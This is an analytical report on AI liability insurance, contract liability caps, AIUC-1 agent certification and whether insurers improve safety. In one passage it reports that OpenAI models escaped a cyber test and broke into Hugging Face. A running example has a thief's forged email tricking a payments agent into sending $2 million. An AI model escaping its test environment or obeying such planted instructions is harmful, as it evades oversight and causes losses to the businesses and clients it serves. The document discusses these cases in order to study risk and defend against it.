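The table CSIS uses to illustrate the retreat makes it look worse than it is. It sets 14 AI harms against eight types of insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, but many are combinations that nobody would expect an insurer to offer, such as product liability insurance for a breach of directors' duties. A business needs only one policy that covers each harm, and the table shows cover for injury and property damage from AI defects under product and general liability insurance. The table also can't show the impact of Verisk's forms, because it is adapted from work that Aon published in 2023, more than two years before the forms took effect.

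Insurers can also cover AI under a policy but cap what they pay for it at a small part of the usual limit. A business with $10 million of cyber insurance might have only $500,000 of cover for AI. Its customers can easily miss this cap, because the business can truthfully tell them that it has AI cover.

Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents, and some existing policies may already leave them out. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a cyber test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CSIS reports that a review written after the incident, with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs, advised security chiefs to check how their cyber policies define a "user". If a policy defines a user as an employee or contractor, the insurer may not have to pay for damage caused by a rogue agent.

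### What specialist policies pay for

A few insurers are moving in the opposite direction and selling policies that name AI losses.

| Seller | What the policy pays for | Highest reported limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Losses when an AI system performs worse than agreed | $50 million |
| AIUC | Losses caused by AI agents, such as leaked personal data | $50 million |
| Armilla | Legal costs and damages from AI errors, poor performance and regulatory violations | $25 million |
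| Testudo | Lawsuits over a business's use of generative AI | None reported |
| CFC | AI losses, named in seven of its product lines | None reported |

Munich Re, which has sold a policy called aiSure since 2018, comes closest to the insurer in the economic model. Its experts examine a customer's AI system before offering cover, and the system's error rate helps to set the premium. Munich Re and the customer then agree on a performance standard. If the standard allowed a lender's AI system for screening mortgage applications to make mistakes in up to 3% of cases and it made them in 5%, Munich Re would pay for the resulting loss, even if nobody had sued.

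AIUC tests agents against its own standard, AIUC-1. To earn a certificate, an agent must reach set scores in quarterly tests, and its owner must install specific safeguards, such as a filter that checks the agent's answers against source documents. Frequent testing suits a product that can change several times during a one-year policy. But AIUC-1 contains no controls for the underlying model's supplier, so a certificate reflects how a business has set up its agent more than the model inside it.

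Armilla sells policies backed by Chaucer and Axis Capital, two insurers in the Lloyd's market. Testudo launched its policy in January 2026 for medium-sized and large businesses that use generative AI. It is a claims-made policy, which normally means it pays only for claims made while it is in force. A business that dropped the policy in 2027 would probably have no cover for a suit filed in 2028 over something its chatbot wrote in 2026.

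CFC added explicit AI wording to its existing products in June 2026, so customers don't need a separate policy. This ends the uncertainty of silent cover, but it doesn't necessarily create work for testers, because an insurer can name a risk in a policy without checking how well the customer manages it. Beazley, another insurer, at least asks customers structured questions about how they govern AI before it offers cover.

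Insurers find it easiest to cover a company that controls its own model. For example, AXA XL sells an addition to its cyber policy that pays for poisoned training data, some infringements of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act. It covers companies that develop or run their own generative models, but not those that only use ChatGPT. This excludes a very large group of businesses that use AI systems neither they nor the insurer can inspect.

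### Cover for frontier developers

OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited by CSIS. The figure is more than a year old and comes from unnamed sources, but it is the best available. That much cover would pay for a fifth of a settlement as large as Anthropic's.

Insurers that specialise in AI told the Hindustan Times that the largest developers' potential liabilities run to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Those insurers want to sell cover, which may bias their estimate, and a potential liability is much less certain than a claim. Still, $300 million is only 3% of $10 billion, the bottom of their range.

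A large company can combine policies from several insurers, each paying for a different layer of the loss, so its total cover can exceed the $50 million limit on one policy. But George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, said that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, and that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth." Trout and colleagues think businesses that use agents could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers share incident data and agree on standards. AIUC would profit from that outcome, so the date may be optimistic.

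OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are insurers that a business owns and funds to insure itself. A captive sets money aside for claims and may be able to pass some of the risk to other insurers. The developer still bears the losses from any risk the captive keeps, so the captive barely changes the developer's incentive to avoid harm and adds little to the money victims can claim.

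Even a small policy can be useful to a developer, because it shows investors and regulators that an outsider has examined the risk and accepted some of it. But an insurer that has sold $50 million of cover loses $50 million whether a failure costs $50 million or $5 billion. It therefore has a financial reason to check that failures are rare, but not to check how far losses could exceed $50 million.

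### Why correlated losses defeat pooling

Insurers can promise to pay for losses much larger than any one premium because few customers have a loss in any one year. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses like the one in the example, each with a 2% chance a year of a $5 million claim. It should expect 20 claims a year, costing $100 million, so it charges each business $100,000. If the claims are independent, the number will vary only modestly from year to year. An insurer with $175 million could pay 35 claims, and there would be more claims than that in fewer than one in 1,000 years.

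Now suppose that all 1,000 businesses use the same model, and the only danger is a fault in it that has a 2% chance each year of causing every business a $5 million loss. The expected cost is still $100 million a year. The insurer would owe nothing in most years, but it would owe $5 billion in a year when the fault occurred, and $175 million would cover only 3.5% of that. Saving the full amount from premiums would take 50 years, and the fault could occur in any of them.

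The insurer could raise the missing money from investors, but they want a return on money they could lose. If they want 5% a year, the $75 million the insurer needs beyond its premiums in the independent case adds $3,750 to each premium, and the $4.9 billion it needs in the correlated case adds $245,000. The premium would rise from about $104,000 to $345,000 for the same expected loss, and many businesses would decline to buy. Adding customers doesn't help if they use the same model, because the worst loss grows as fast as the premiums.

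Real AI systems fall somewhere between these cases. Businesses use different versions of a model for different purposes, and some have safeguards that would catch a fault. But if a fault harmed only 100 of the 1,000 businesses, the insurer would still owe $500 million, nearly three times what it held. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, which means that many policyholders share a supplier.

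Even without a technical fault, a court ruling that raises the standard of care for everyone who uses a chatbot could make thousands of policyholders more likely to be found liable at the same time.

Insurers normally protect themselves from large losses by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, point out that a faulty model could cause losses for many of a reinsurer's customers at once, leaving the reinsurer with the same problem on a larger scale. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said that the market lacked enough capacity for frontier developers, and that insurers can't afford 1,000 or 10,000 losses from one provider's mistake.

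Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at model suppliers for now. This would let insurers sell AI cover without risking ruin, but the policies might then leave out the risk that their buyers most have in common. They also expect private insurers to struggle with catastrophes costing tens of billions of dollars, and consider losses above roughly $50 billion almost uninsurable without government support. They add that no institution could insure against human extinction.

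### Do warnings of a gap help to sell policies?

Companies that sell AI insurance supply much of the evidence that businesses lack it. Testudo compiled the lawsuit figures that CSIS quotes, and AIUC led the report that popularised the 90% estimate. A business that believes it has no AI cover may buy a new policy for losses that its existing policies already cover. Jones Day's list of those losses can help businesses avoid this.

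The Geneva Association's survey has a similar weakness. It questioned 600 corporate insurance decision-makers in six countries. More than 90% said they needed cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But they did not have to commit to buying it, and if silent cover is as common as the industry claims, many of them already have some of this cover.

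Insurers may also be creating part of the gap. Gretchen Hoff Varner, a lawyer who has advised insurers on AI exclusions, said that insurers had earlier excluded cyber losses from ordinary policies and built a new product to cover them, and were now applying "that same playbook" to AI. The exclusions can still be reasonable, since an insurer can't price a risk it hasn't identified. But customers could end up paying a second premium for cover that their ordinary policies used to include.

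These suspicions seem justified for most businesses that use AI, at least until renewals show how many have lost cover. They are less justified for frontier developers, because Aon arranged OpenAI's cover and would earn more by arranging a larger policy, so it has little reason to pretend that the market can't supply one.

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes the exclusions. In October 2026 Nick Studer, who runs its broking business, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and lead to more uncertainty and disputes. For example, if a builder asks a chatbot to summarise a safety manual, misses a step and injures a passer-by, the builder and the insurer could argue for years about whether the injury arose out of generative AI.

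Marsh represents the businesses that buy insurance, so it would be expected to argue for broad cover. Studer did accept that AI agents create some new risks. But Marsh also said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if their insurer imposed an AI exclusion, so an insurer that uses its new right to exclude AI may lose customers to one that doesn't.

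## How do contracts and certification make businesses pay for AI safety work?

When a business loses money because of an AI system, contracts usually determine who bears the loss. The developer has a contract with the deployer, which often has another with its customer. The business that bears most of the loss has the strongest reason to pay for testing.

### What frontier developers promise

Contracts use a few standard terms to divide losses. A warranty is a promise about the product, and a seller that breaks it may owe damages. Under an indemnity, one side agrees to pay if an outsider sues the other. A cap limits what one side can owe the other. Audit rights let a customer inspect its supplier, or at least read an inspector's report. A customer can also require the supplier to carry insurance, so that there is money to collect.

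Frontier developers promise fairly little in their standard terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, provide its models "as is", with no promise of accurate output. They limit Anthropic's liability to "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months" and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Anthropic's indemnity covers only intellectual property claims, such as a novelist's suit over copied text. Customers must judge whether an output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it.

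OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 is similar. OpenAI warrants that its services will broadly match their documentation, and its twelve-month cap does not apply to gross negligence (extreme carelessness) or wilful misconduct. OpenAI updated the agreement in December 2025, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. ConductAtlas's machine-written summary of the later version includes the same cap. Large customers can negotiate better terms but rarely publish them.

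### Who bears a wrong $2 million payment?

Suppose a payments company uses an AI agent built on a frontier developer's model to pay invoices for its clients. The company has paid the developer $150,000 over the past year. A thief emails the agent a forged notice of changed bank details, and the agent sends the thief $2 million of a client's money, which the client wants back.

The payments company, as the deployer, can normally recover at most $150,000 from the developer, or 7.5% of the loss. It therefore bears at least $1.85 million and may well bear the full loss. To recover anything, it would have to show that the developer broke the contract or was careless, which is hard when the developer made no promise about the model's accuracy. The developer could also argue that money owed to a client is an indirect loss.

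A business that uses OpenAI's own agent features has an even weaker case. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) state, "You are responsible for transactions made on your behalf," and require the customer to set appropriate limits and review what the agent does.

The client never agreed to the developer's cap, so it could try suing the developer directly. But American courts are often reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI's customers must also indemnify it against outside claims related to their applications, and the cap doesn't apply to indemnities. The payments company could end up paying both the client's $2 million and OpenAI's lawyers. Similarly, a pedestrian hit by an AI-controlled delivery robot could sue OpenAI, which could then ask the robot's operator to pay under the same term.

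The payments company may have capped its own liability to the client, or may not have $2 million.

| Case | Developer pays | Deployer pays | Client loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays up to its cap | $150,000 | $1,850,000 | $0 |
| Developer owes nothing | $0 | $2,000,000 | $0 |
| Developer owes nothing, and the deployer's cap is $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 | $1,800,000 |
| Developer owes nothing, and the deployer has only $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $1,500,000 |

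A careful client would therefore ask for a high cap and proof of insurance. A high cap is worth little if the deployer can't pay, and insurance is worth little if the policy excludes mistakes by agents. Senator Blackburn's draft bill, which would bar companies from enforcing unreasonable limits on liability, might move some of the loss back to developers.

### Why the deployer buys precautions

If such a payment has a 3% chance of happening each year, the deployer's expected annual loss is $55,500, even if the developer pays up to its cap. Having a person approve every payment above $50,000 might cost $15,000 a year in staff time and reduce the chance to 1%, which would cut the expected loss by $37,000. Testing the agent with forged emails, before launch and after each model update, might cost $12,000 a year and reduce the chance further to 0.25%, which would cut the expected loss by another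 $13,875. Each measure saves more than it costs, so the deployer would buy both.

The developer's expected loss from this customer is at most $4,500 a year. It could spread the cost of a better model over many customers, but the cap still gives it too little reason to build one. If 1,000 deployers faced the same risk, a model improvement that cut the chance from 3% to 1% for each of them would prevent $40 million of expected losses a year but save the developer only $3 million. If the developer considered only its contractual liability, it would reject an improvement that cost $5 million a year. Competition may help, because deployers would pay more for a model that resists forged emails, but only if they can tell which model does.

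Putting most of the loss on the deployer makes some sense, because only the deployer can set a payment limit, a cheap precaution that would stop the agent from sending $2 million. But the deployer can't retrain the model, so it mostly buys safeguards around the model.

It also has to keep checking them. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI must notify customers if an update materially reduces what its service can do. An update that made a model easier to fool with forged emails might not count. In July 2026, AIUC submitted its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response recommends that banks reassess an agent when its model, instructions, tools or spending authority change. The advice is sensible, and following it would give testers such as AIUC repeat business.

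Audit rights help deployers less. OpenAI's customers can ask once a year for its latest security audit report, but this covers how OpenAI protects its services, not whether the payments company's agent falls for forged emails. In Fortune (2026), Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, suggests that big businesses may demand independent audits of the models they buy. Brundage runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits and is partly funded by AIUC. A bank that spends $100 million a year on models might get the audit it demands, but a payments company that spends $150,000 almost certainly wouldn't.

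### What does an AIUC-1 certificate involve?

Few clients can test a supplier's agent themselves, so they may ask for a certificate instead. AIUC-1, a standard for agents that AIUC launched in 2025, covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society. Cabahu's *axigetik*, an advertisement for a compliance service, lists 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls in the January 2026 version. The totals probably differ because the standard changed between releases and the two companies count controls differently.

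The parts on wrong payments are quite specific. AIUC gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool. The business has to restrict which tools the agent can use, limit the rate or size of its transactions, and record each time it uses a tool. A tester then tries to make the agent act without authority or open restricted data. Human approval for sensitive actions is an optional "supplemental" control. The payments company could therefore earn a certificate without human approval, the precaution that saved it $37,000 in the earlier example, although a strict payment limit might work just as well.

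Other parts of AIUC-1 are looser. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* describes a requirement to "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Zeltser warns that companies can meet some of the safety and society requirements with documents alone, and he advises buyers to ask what testing was done.

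AIUC shares the checking with outside auditors it accredits. An auditor reviews the business's controls once a year, while AIUC tests the agent at least every quarter. AIUC then reviews the evidence and issues the certificate. Schellman, an American audit firm, was the first authorised auditor. The British standards body BSI also audits operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Sensiba has provisional accreditation while it completes an audit under observation. CompliancePoint estimates that a business with AI governance already in place may be able to get certified in five to ten weeks.

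Certified companies include UiPath, an automation software company audited by Schellman, and ElevenLabs, whose voice agents handle customer support and sales calls. *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment* reports that ElevenLabs used its certificate to get insurance for what its agents do. The company called the policy the first to cover AI agents specifically. In Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, co-founder Mati Staniszewski presents the security framework and the insurance together as a way to reduce business customers' risk. Those customers are better off with both than with a certificate alone, because the insurance may pay for a failure that the tests missed.

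The main alternative to AIUC-1 is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that requires an organisation to have a documented system for managing risk throughout an AI system's life. Fini explains that companies prove compliance through an accredited audit followed by surveillance audits. A payments company could meet ISO/IEC 42001 with a sound procedure for setting payment limits, even if an employee had typed an extra zero into one AI agent's limit. AIUC-1's tests should be better at catching that error, but they won't show whether the company will manage its next agent well. Zeltser therefore recommends looking for both certificates. ISO/IEC 42001 also has more outside supervision, because independent accreditation bodies approve its certifiers, whereas AIUC approves its own auditors.

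### How large is the market, and what are the jobs?

The British count remains the most useful official measure of the assurance market. The companies it covers average 24 staff and £1.9 million of value added each. These averages can mislead, because a few large firms that also sell other services may employ a big share of the staff. The market would have to grow about 30% a year for eleven years to reach the government's projection for 2035.

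There is less evidence about individual specialists. *Armilla AI*, a profile from Lloyd's, puts the insurance agency's staff at between 11 and 100. AIUC started with $15 million from investors, including the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, according to Fortune. That money shows that investors expect a market, but not that AIUC has customers. Sensiba, which wants to audit AI agents, repeats a forecast that agents will power 40% of business applications within two years. Even if that is right, businesses could spend very little on checking the agents they adopt.

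Supplier counts also leave out much of the work, because deployers employ many of the people who do it. The table shows the main roles, using the payment agent as an example. AIUC recommends separating the people who build and run a system from those who check it, so the table lists them separately.

| Role | Usual employer | Work on the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment owner | Deployer | Decides what the agent may do, sets its limits and answers for the result |
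| Monitoring engineer | Deployer or software supplier | Watches the agent's payments and stops it if something looks wrong |
| Independent validator | Deployer, outside the building team | Challenges the risk rating, test plan and limits before launch |
| Internal auditor | Deployer | Checks that the safeguards exist and work |
| Compliance consultant | Consultancy | Finds gaps and prepares evidence before an outside audit |
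| External auditor | Audit firm | Examines the evidence and writes a report for the certifier |
| Adversarial tester | AIUC or a testing firm | Tries to trick the agent into paying the wrong person |
| Underwriter | Insurer | Decides whether to cover the agent, and at what price |
| Contract lawyer | Any of the parties | Negotiates caps, indemnities and insurance requirements |

A small deployer would probably give several of these jobs to one person, which saves money but makes independent checking difficult.

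### Does a certificate mean less risk?

A business that sells an agent may want a certificate mainly to win customers. Zeltser points out that the seller chooses both its auditor and what the audit covers, and that AIUC-1 doesn't define an "AI agent". The payments company could get a certificate for an agent that only answers questions about invoices, then show it to a client whose invoices are paid by a different agent. An attentive client would notice, but many purchasing departments only want to see a certificate.

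Suppose the payments company can choose between two auditors whose certificates look the same to clients. The strict auditor charges $30,000 more and would find faults. Fixing them would cut the chance of the wrong payment from 3% to 1%. The lenient auditor would find nothing. If the company would bear the full $2 million loss, the strict audit saves it $40,000 in expected losses and is worth the extra money. If the company has capped its liability at $200,000, the strict audit saves it only $4,000, so it would hire the lenient auditor. A certificate is therefore weaker evidence of safety when the seller has shifted most of the loss to its customers.

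Auditors also have a reason to please their clients, because they compete for repeat business. Zeltser says promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2, an older type of security report. On its sales page, Sensiba offers to help clients find gaps and plan the audit. This could make an agent safer, but the auditor may then be judging work it helped to plan. Schellman says it assesses clients but doesn't advise them, which avoids that problem, but its clients still pay it and can hire another auditor the next year.

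AIUC has a potential conflict of interest because it writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents failed. That reply is reasonable if AIUC keeps much of the insured loss. But Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports AIUC's claim that "the world's most trusted insurers" back its policies, so those insurers may bear most of the loss. They could stop backing AIUC if its testing were poor, but probably only after paying some claims. If a certified business doesn't buy a policy, AIUC risks only its reputation.

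AIUC also has links to Anthropic, a model supplier. Mann invested in AIUC, and, according to AIUC's *The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15M*, its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was Anthropic's first product and go-to-market hire. There is no sign that these links influenced AIUC's standard, which the Cloud Security Alliance says covers a business's checks on its suppliers. But customers could reasonably ask how AIUC would handle a fault in Anthropic's models.

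AIUC acknowledges that certification is different from assurance and doesn't guarantee safety. It also warns that relying on a few testers or methods could create "correlated false confidence". For example, if every certified agent passed the same flawed test, a thief who found the flaw could rob many of their users.

Compulsory audits wouldn't by themselves remove the conflict of interest. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that, under current proposals for licensed auditors, developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers. Fathom campaigns for independent verification, but its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's proposal.

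The best evidence that AIUC-1 works would be that certified agents cause fewer or smaller losses than similar uncertified ones, but the standard is too new to have much of a record. In the meantime, Zeltser suggests asking which agent, model version, tools and data the audit covered, and requesting the latest quarterly test results. The payments company's client should also ask how much of a $2 million mistake the company would have to pay out of its own funds.

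## Does insurance make companies safer, or only move the cost?

When a payments company insures its AI agent, the insurer covers some of the cost of a wrong payment. Whether the agent then makes fewer wrong payments depends on what else the insurer does. Legal scholars have argued for years about "regulation by insurance", the idea that insurers can act as private regulators and reduce the harm their customers cause. Most of their evidence comes from older risks such as fires, car crashes, pollution and hacking.

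### The case for insurers as regulators

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made a well-known case in 2012 that insurance can make companies safer. Their argument, condensed in the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, is that an insurer has already collected its customers' premiums, so it makes more money when they avoid claims. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can also require it, lower its premiums and win customers from its rivals. Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, while government agencies usually don't.

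Insurers can also find out what their customers do. They can check a customer's application and refuse a claim if the customer lied on the application. Pollution insurers send engineers to see how landfills are built. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* identifies seven kinds of regulatory activity by liability insurers, including research and dealings with public regulators.

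An insurer can pay for safety that its customers wouldn't buy for themselves. Ben-Shahar and Logue's example is Lojack, a transmitter that helps recover stolen cars. It deters thieves from stealing other people's cars too, so a driver who buys one gets only part of the benefit. A company that insures many cars gets more of it, and car insurers often gave Lojack owners a 20% discount.

Insurance also leaves customers with a choice. A regulator usually has to require a safeguard of everyone or no one, whereas an insurer can offer a discount to customers who adopt it. In the earlier example, having a person approve large payments reduced expected losses by $37,000 a year. If an insurer took that amount off the premium, a company that could do the checks for $15,000 would adopt them, and one that needed $50,000 of night staff would decline.

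### The case against

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that most of this activity only limits the moral hazard that insurance itself creates. The business with the $5 million risk, for example, buys $40,000 of testing while it is uninsured. If an insurer sells it full cover at a flat price, it stops testing. It resumes if the insurer makes testing a condition of cover. The insurer can cite the testing as proof of its influence, but the business is no safer than it was before it bought the policy.

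To settle the dispute, we therefore need to know what the same companies would have done without insurance, which a list of insurers' inspections and requirements doesn't show.

Competition can also discourage insurers from investing in safety. Suppose an insurer with 50 customers spends $1 million to develop a safeguard that cuts each customer's expected claims by $10,000 a year. The insurer saves $500,000 in the first year. If its rivals then copy the safeguard and offer the same customers a $10,000 discount, it has to match them and never recovers the remaining $500,000. An insurer with all 1,000 customers in the market would save $10 million in the first year.

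Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, argue that insurers can profit when risks grow. When cyber insurers pay ransoms, they help hackers finance more attacks, and more attacks make more businesses want insurance. This seems to explain what insurers might lobby for together better than how one insurer treats its customers, because an insurer that lets a customer get hacked pays the whole claim but shares any extra demand with its rivals.

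Liability insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. Trout cites Shauhin Talesh's research on employers' insurance against discrimination claims. Talesh found that insurers mostly coached employers on how to avoid being sued, and did less to promote a healthy workplace.

### Trout's two steps

In December 2025, Trout proposed a way to work out when each side is right. He works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, but he finished the research before joining and other organisations funded it.

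Trout first asks how much insurance could improve the care companies take. A perfectly informed company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would already take the right amount of care, so insurance couldn't improve on it. Real companies differ from this ideal because of what Trout calls distortions. A company may lack the assets to pay for the harm it causes, expect a government bailout, underestimate rare accidents, or neglect safety research because its competitors would benefit from the results. Insurers could prevent more harm where these distortions are larger.

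Suppose the owner of the business in the example thinks the chance of a $5 million claim is 0.5%, when it is really 2%. Testing would halve the chance, so the owner expects it to save $12,500 and refuses to spend $40,000 on it. Then a client insists that the business carry insurance, and the insurer charges $100,000 without testing or $50,000 with it. The business now tests, and insurance has therefore cut the true chance of harm from 2% to 1%. Without the client's demand, an owner this optimistic would think the policy was overpriced and wouldn't buy it.

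Trout expects insurance to help least with small, frequent harms to a company's own customers, because unsafe products already cost a company sales and reputation. He expects it to help more with harm to outsiders, and most with rare accidents costing over $100 million. Many everyday AI errors, such as bad advice from a shop's chatbot, fall into the least promising group. But Trout accepts that market pressure is weaker when customers can't judge a product's safety, as they often can't with AI.

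The second step is to ask how much of that improvement an insurer will achieve. Insurance creates moral hazard, which grows with the amount of cover, so the insurer's efforts have to outweigh it for companies to become safer. Trout identifies four factors, which the last column of the table applies to a typical business that uses an AI agent.

| Factor | Insurers tend to do more when | The typical AI deployer |
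|---|---|---|
| Policyholder | It is a large company that can supply good information | Often small, with few records |
| Risk | Possible losses are large, the technology is stable and the law is clear | Smaller losses, changing models and unsettled law |
| Insurer | It specialises in one industry or belongs to its policyholders | A general insurer or a young, investor-owned specialist |
| Insurance market | One insurer, or a few, can keep the benefits of safety work | Several insurers competing for new customers |

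On most of these factors, AI deployers look like poor candidates. People in the insurance industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. The largest reported limit on a specialist AI policy is half that. In a new market, insurers also tend to offer small policies, check fairly little and wait to learn the risk from claims. They may charge too little, to win customers and collect data faster.

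Unclear law also weakens an insurer's incentive to prevent harm. Under a negligence rule, an insurer may find it cheaper to defend a careless customer than to get that customer to take precautions. Trout thinks clear, strict liability would lead insurers to spend more of their money on preventing harm.

Abraham and Schwarcz agree with him that specialist insurers can be good at reducing losses, and nuclear insurance is the usual example. AIUC is also a specialist, and its quarterly tests give a small customer much closer attention than it would normally get. Its business depends on making those tests cheap enough to sell with small policies.

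Trout doesn't try to measure any of these effects, so we can't use his framework to predict the net effect when some factors favor safety and others work against it. For example, a specialist insurer with a small customer and a fast-changing model could reduce harm or increase it.

### The record on fires, workplaces, cars and pollution

Fire insurance is one of the older examples of insurance making property safer. When Philadelphia grew tenfold in the 1700s, insurers encouraged people to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment. Later, property insurers paid for standards and certificates for electrical equipment. A brick house also protects its neighbours, so an insurer that covers most of the street gains more from it than the owner does. It helped that inspectors could recognise brick walls and that the walls stayed the same from year to year, whereas an AI agent can change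 whenever its supplier updates the model.

From the 1910s, American states made employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault, and insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers. Trout reports that injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945, but machinery also improved in those years, and the figure doesn't separate out the insurers' contribution.

Ben-Shahar and Logue mention more direct evidence that workplaces became safer when insurers based premiums on each employer's own claims. The effect was clearest in larger firms. A large factory has enough injuries for an insurer to judge its safety from its record, but a business with a 2% chance of a claim each year would have one claim in 50 years on average. An insurer could learn little from that business's past claims about how carefully it uses AI.

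Car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new cars and publishes the results, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. Deaths per mile driven in the United States fell by 90% over the twentieth century. Trout says insurers contributed to this, but so did better roads, seat belts and emergency medicine.

A better test comes from programmes in which drivers let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. Jin and Vasserman, whose study Trout cites, found that safer drivers were more likely to join, so the programmes would have looked effective even if they had not changed how anyone drove. But the drivers who joined also became 30% safer.

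Trout also cites a 2004 study by Cohen and Dehejia, which found strong evidence that car insurance creates moral hazard. The two results are compatible, because drivers may take less care when an insurer will pay for a crash, and more care when the insurer monitors their driving and charges them more for driving badly. For AI, this suggests that insurance alone won't make a deployer careful, and that the insurer has to monitor how the system behaves and set the price accordingly.

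Studies of pollution insurance give mixed results. Boomhower (2019) studied drilling companies, some of which could escape the cost of environmental damage through bankruptcy. Trout cites this study as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. For routine pollution, he reports that insurance sometimes increased harm and at best reduced it slightly, based on studies that include one of pollution insurance in China. He reports better results for oil spills and leaks from storage tanks.

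He presents this as evidence that insurers do best with catastrophes. But a leaking underground tank rarely costs anything like $100 million, his own threshold for a catastrophe. So the tank studies may be more encouraging about ordinary accidents than he suggests, at least when an insurer can inspect the equipment. He also reports the direction of the effect but not its size, so we can't tell from his account whether a similar gain would justify the cost of checking AI systems.

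### Why cyber insurers learned so little

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. The hope was that insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked, offer discounts for them, and update their requirements every year. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) say the market grew but did little to improve security. Schwarcz also co-wrote the 2022 critique of regulation by insurance, and Wolff is a professor of cybersecurity policy.

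Insurers relied mainly on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. A proper inspection needed technical experts, whom most insurers didn't employ. Brokers and clients also pressed for light checks, and an insurer that insisted on thorough ones could lose business. Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry.

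This can work well for the insurer. Suppose it covers 1,000 retailers, each of which would lose $5 million in a successful attack. Half have set up their security properly and face a 1% chance of a successful attack each year, and the other half face a 3% chance. The insurer should expect 20 claims a year, and it can pay for them by charging every retailer $100,000. Accurate premiums would be $50,000 for a careful retailer and $150,000 for a careless one, but if all 1,000 gave the same answers on the questionnaire, the insurer can't tell which are careless. A careless retailer that improved its security would therefore save nothing on its premium, instead of the $100,000 a year it would save under accurate pricing.

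To learn which safeguards work, an insurer would need to know which ones were in place at companies that suffered attacks and at companies that didn't. Even insurers' own claims files were often incomplete. According to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), the lawyers insurers supplied sometimes didn't want anyone to record this information because a claimant might use it in court.

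Before an insurer can set a discount for access controls, it needs to know how common they are both among companies that were breached and among those that weren't. A 2025 IBM study found that 13% of the companies surveyed had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and that 97% of those had no access controls on their AI systems. If 97% of the other companies had none either, then companies with controls were breached just as often as companies without them.

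Hackers also changed their methods. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, which doubled or tripled premiums for many customers. Few companies had to report attacks unless personal data was involved, so insurers could learn little from public records. Congress didn't pass a wider reporting law for critical infrastructure until 2022.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have since improved. According to Trout, they now scan customers' systems continuously, get information from cloud providers, and broadly agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and software that detects intruders on individual computers. Riedenstein also credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Its spread is a success for insurance if insurers brought it about, but it took many years and others were recommending it too.

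Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable, but this is weaker evidence that it makes companies safer, because the insurer of the 1,000 retailers would also be profitable without giving any of them a reason to improve. He argues that even crude premiums discourage excessive risk, because a company pays more as it does more business. Premiums based on revenue do this less well, since a payments company could hand all its payments to an AI agent without changing its revenue.

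By May 2026, Wolff was a little more positive, writing in Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* that cyber insurers made better recommendations as they gathered more data. Regulators also became more active after an attack on a major American oil pipeline, so insurers can't take all the credit for later improvements.

### Do AI insurers have better data?

In some ways, AI insurers have worse data. Companies can keep many AI failures secret, so the known cases are mostly those that caused visible harm or led to lawsuits. A business hit by malware may never find out that an AI system wrote it. AI losses also fall under several types of insurance, which makes it harder for one team of underwriters to build experience. And when a model changes, last year's claims may involve a system nobody uses any more.

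But AI insurers can test the product. Trout notes that testers can attack a live AI system quite cheaply, whereas nobody could deliberately cause nuclear accidents to learn about them. An insurer could send the payment agent 1,000 forged emails and count how often it pays the thief.

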